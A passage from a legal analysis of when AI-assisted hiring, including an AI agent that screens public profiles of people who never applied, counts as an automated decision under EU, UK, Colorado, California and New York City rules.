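Suppose the employer now has one interview to offer. The software suggests one person, but the manager can open all 400 files, which formally gives the manager more freedom than any other variant. In the table's version, the manager reads the suggested person's file, agrees, and rejects the other 399 applicants without reading their files. The decision about the suggested person is human under most of the tests. The other 399 are in the same position as applicants below a cut-off. The closest example in Colorado's adopted rules is a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

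A different manager could change the result even if the software stayed the same. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, a blog post from a compliance software company, makes the general point that the same tool can support decisions in one configuration and effectively make them in another. For example, a manager might ignore the suggestion, read 30 files in order of arrival and invite somebody from those. Rejecting the other 370 applicants unread would be careless, but it would not be an automated decision, because the software's evaluation would have had no effect on them. Article 22A on its face makes any decision without meaningful human involvement an automated one, but the ICO first asks whether a system is making a decision about the person.

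Most managers would fall between these two. If a manager reads the suggested file and 50 others, and picks someone else for half of all vacancies, an EU court would have difficulty finding that the employer draws strongly on the suggestion. In Colorado, the result could change from one vacancy to the next, because a decision that goes against the output is evidence for the employer.

### People who never applied

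In the last variant, nobody applies. The employer asks an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to find suitable people from public profiles. Suppose its search matches 3,000 profiles. The agent opens 300 of them and returns ten names, each with reasons. The manager reads the ten profiles and contacts four people.

The manager considered all ten, so the choice among them is largely human. The 2,700 people whose profiles the agent never opened are hard to call subjects of a decision, because it reached no conclusion about them individually. Counting such people as rejected would also give absurd numbers, such as nearly 180,000 rejections per vacancy at the Danish job portal Jobindex.

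The 290 people whose profiles the agent opened and dropped have a much better case. The agent analysed their personal data and concluded that they were less suitable than the ten it shortlisted. This fits the ICO's draft definition of a decision as a conclusion "reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence what somebody does next.

It is harder to say whether the decision significantly affected the 290 who were dropped. If the employer also advertises the job, they can still apply, and they lost little more than an invitation. If the employer fills the job only through the agent, they had no other way to be considered. Even then, they would have trouble proving the effect, because Austria's highest administrative court requires an actual decision with an established effect on the person, and someone whom an agent dropped has no rejection email to use as evidence.

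Colorado's Act protects job applicants who live in the state and "any individual" whose opportunity in Colorado a business evaluates in a consequential decision. The 290 could fit the second description without having applied. However, the Act excludes "search" from consequential decisions, and its duties fit the situation badly, because the employer would have to send an explanation within 30 days to 290 people who never applied. California's regulations don't exempt search tools, but it is doubtful whether an employer denies a job to someone who never asked for it.

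New York City's rules give the clearest answer. They define a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position, so the law doesn't cover the 290, however much weight the agent's judgement had. An employer there could avoid the audit law, at least for that stage, by screening people who haven't applied instead of applicants.

The British position may become clearer. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the regulator asked for evidence on AI agents to inform its statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The request's themes included logging and who counts as the controller, the organisation responsible for the use of the data. Without a record of which profiles the agent opened, even the employer can't tell the 290 from the 2,700. But a full log would leave the employer holding assessments of 290 people who don't know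 it has looked at them, and EU and UK data protection law generally requires it to tell them.
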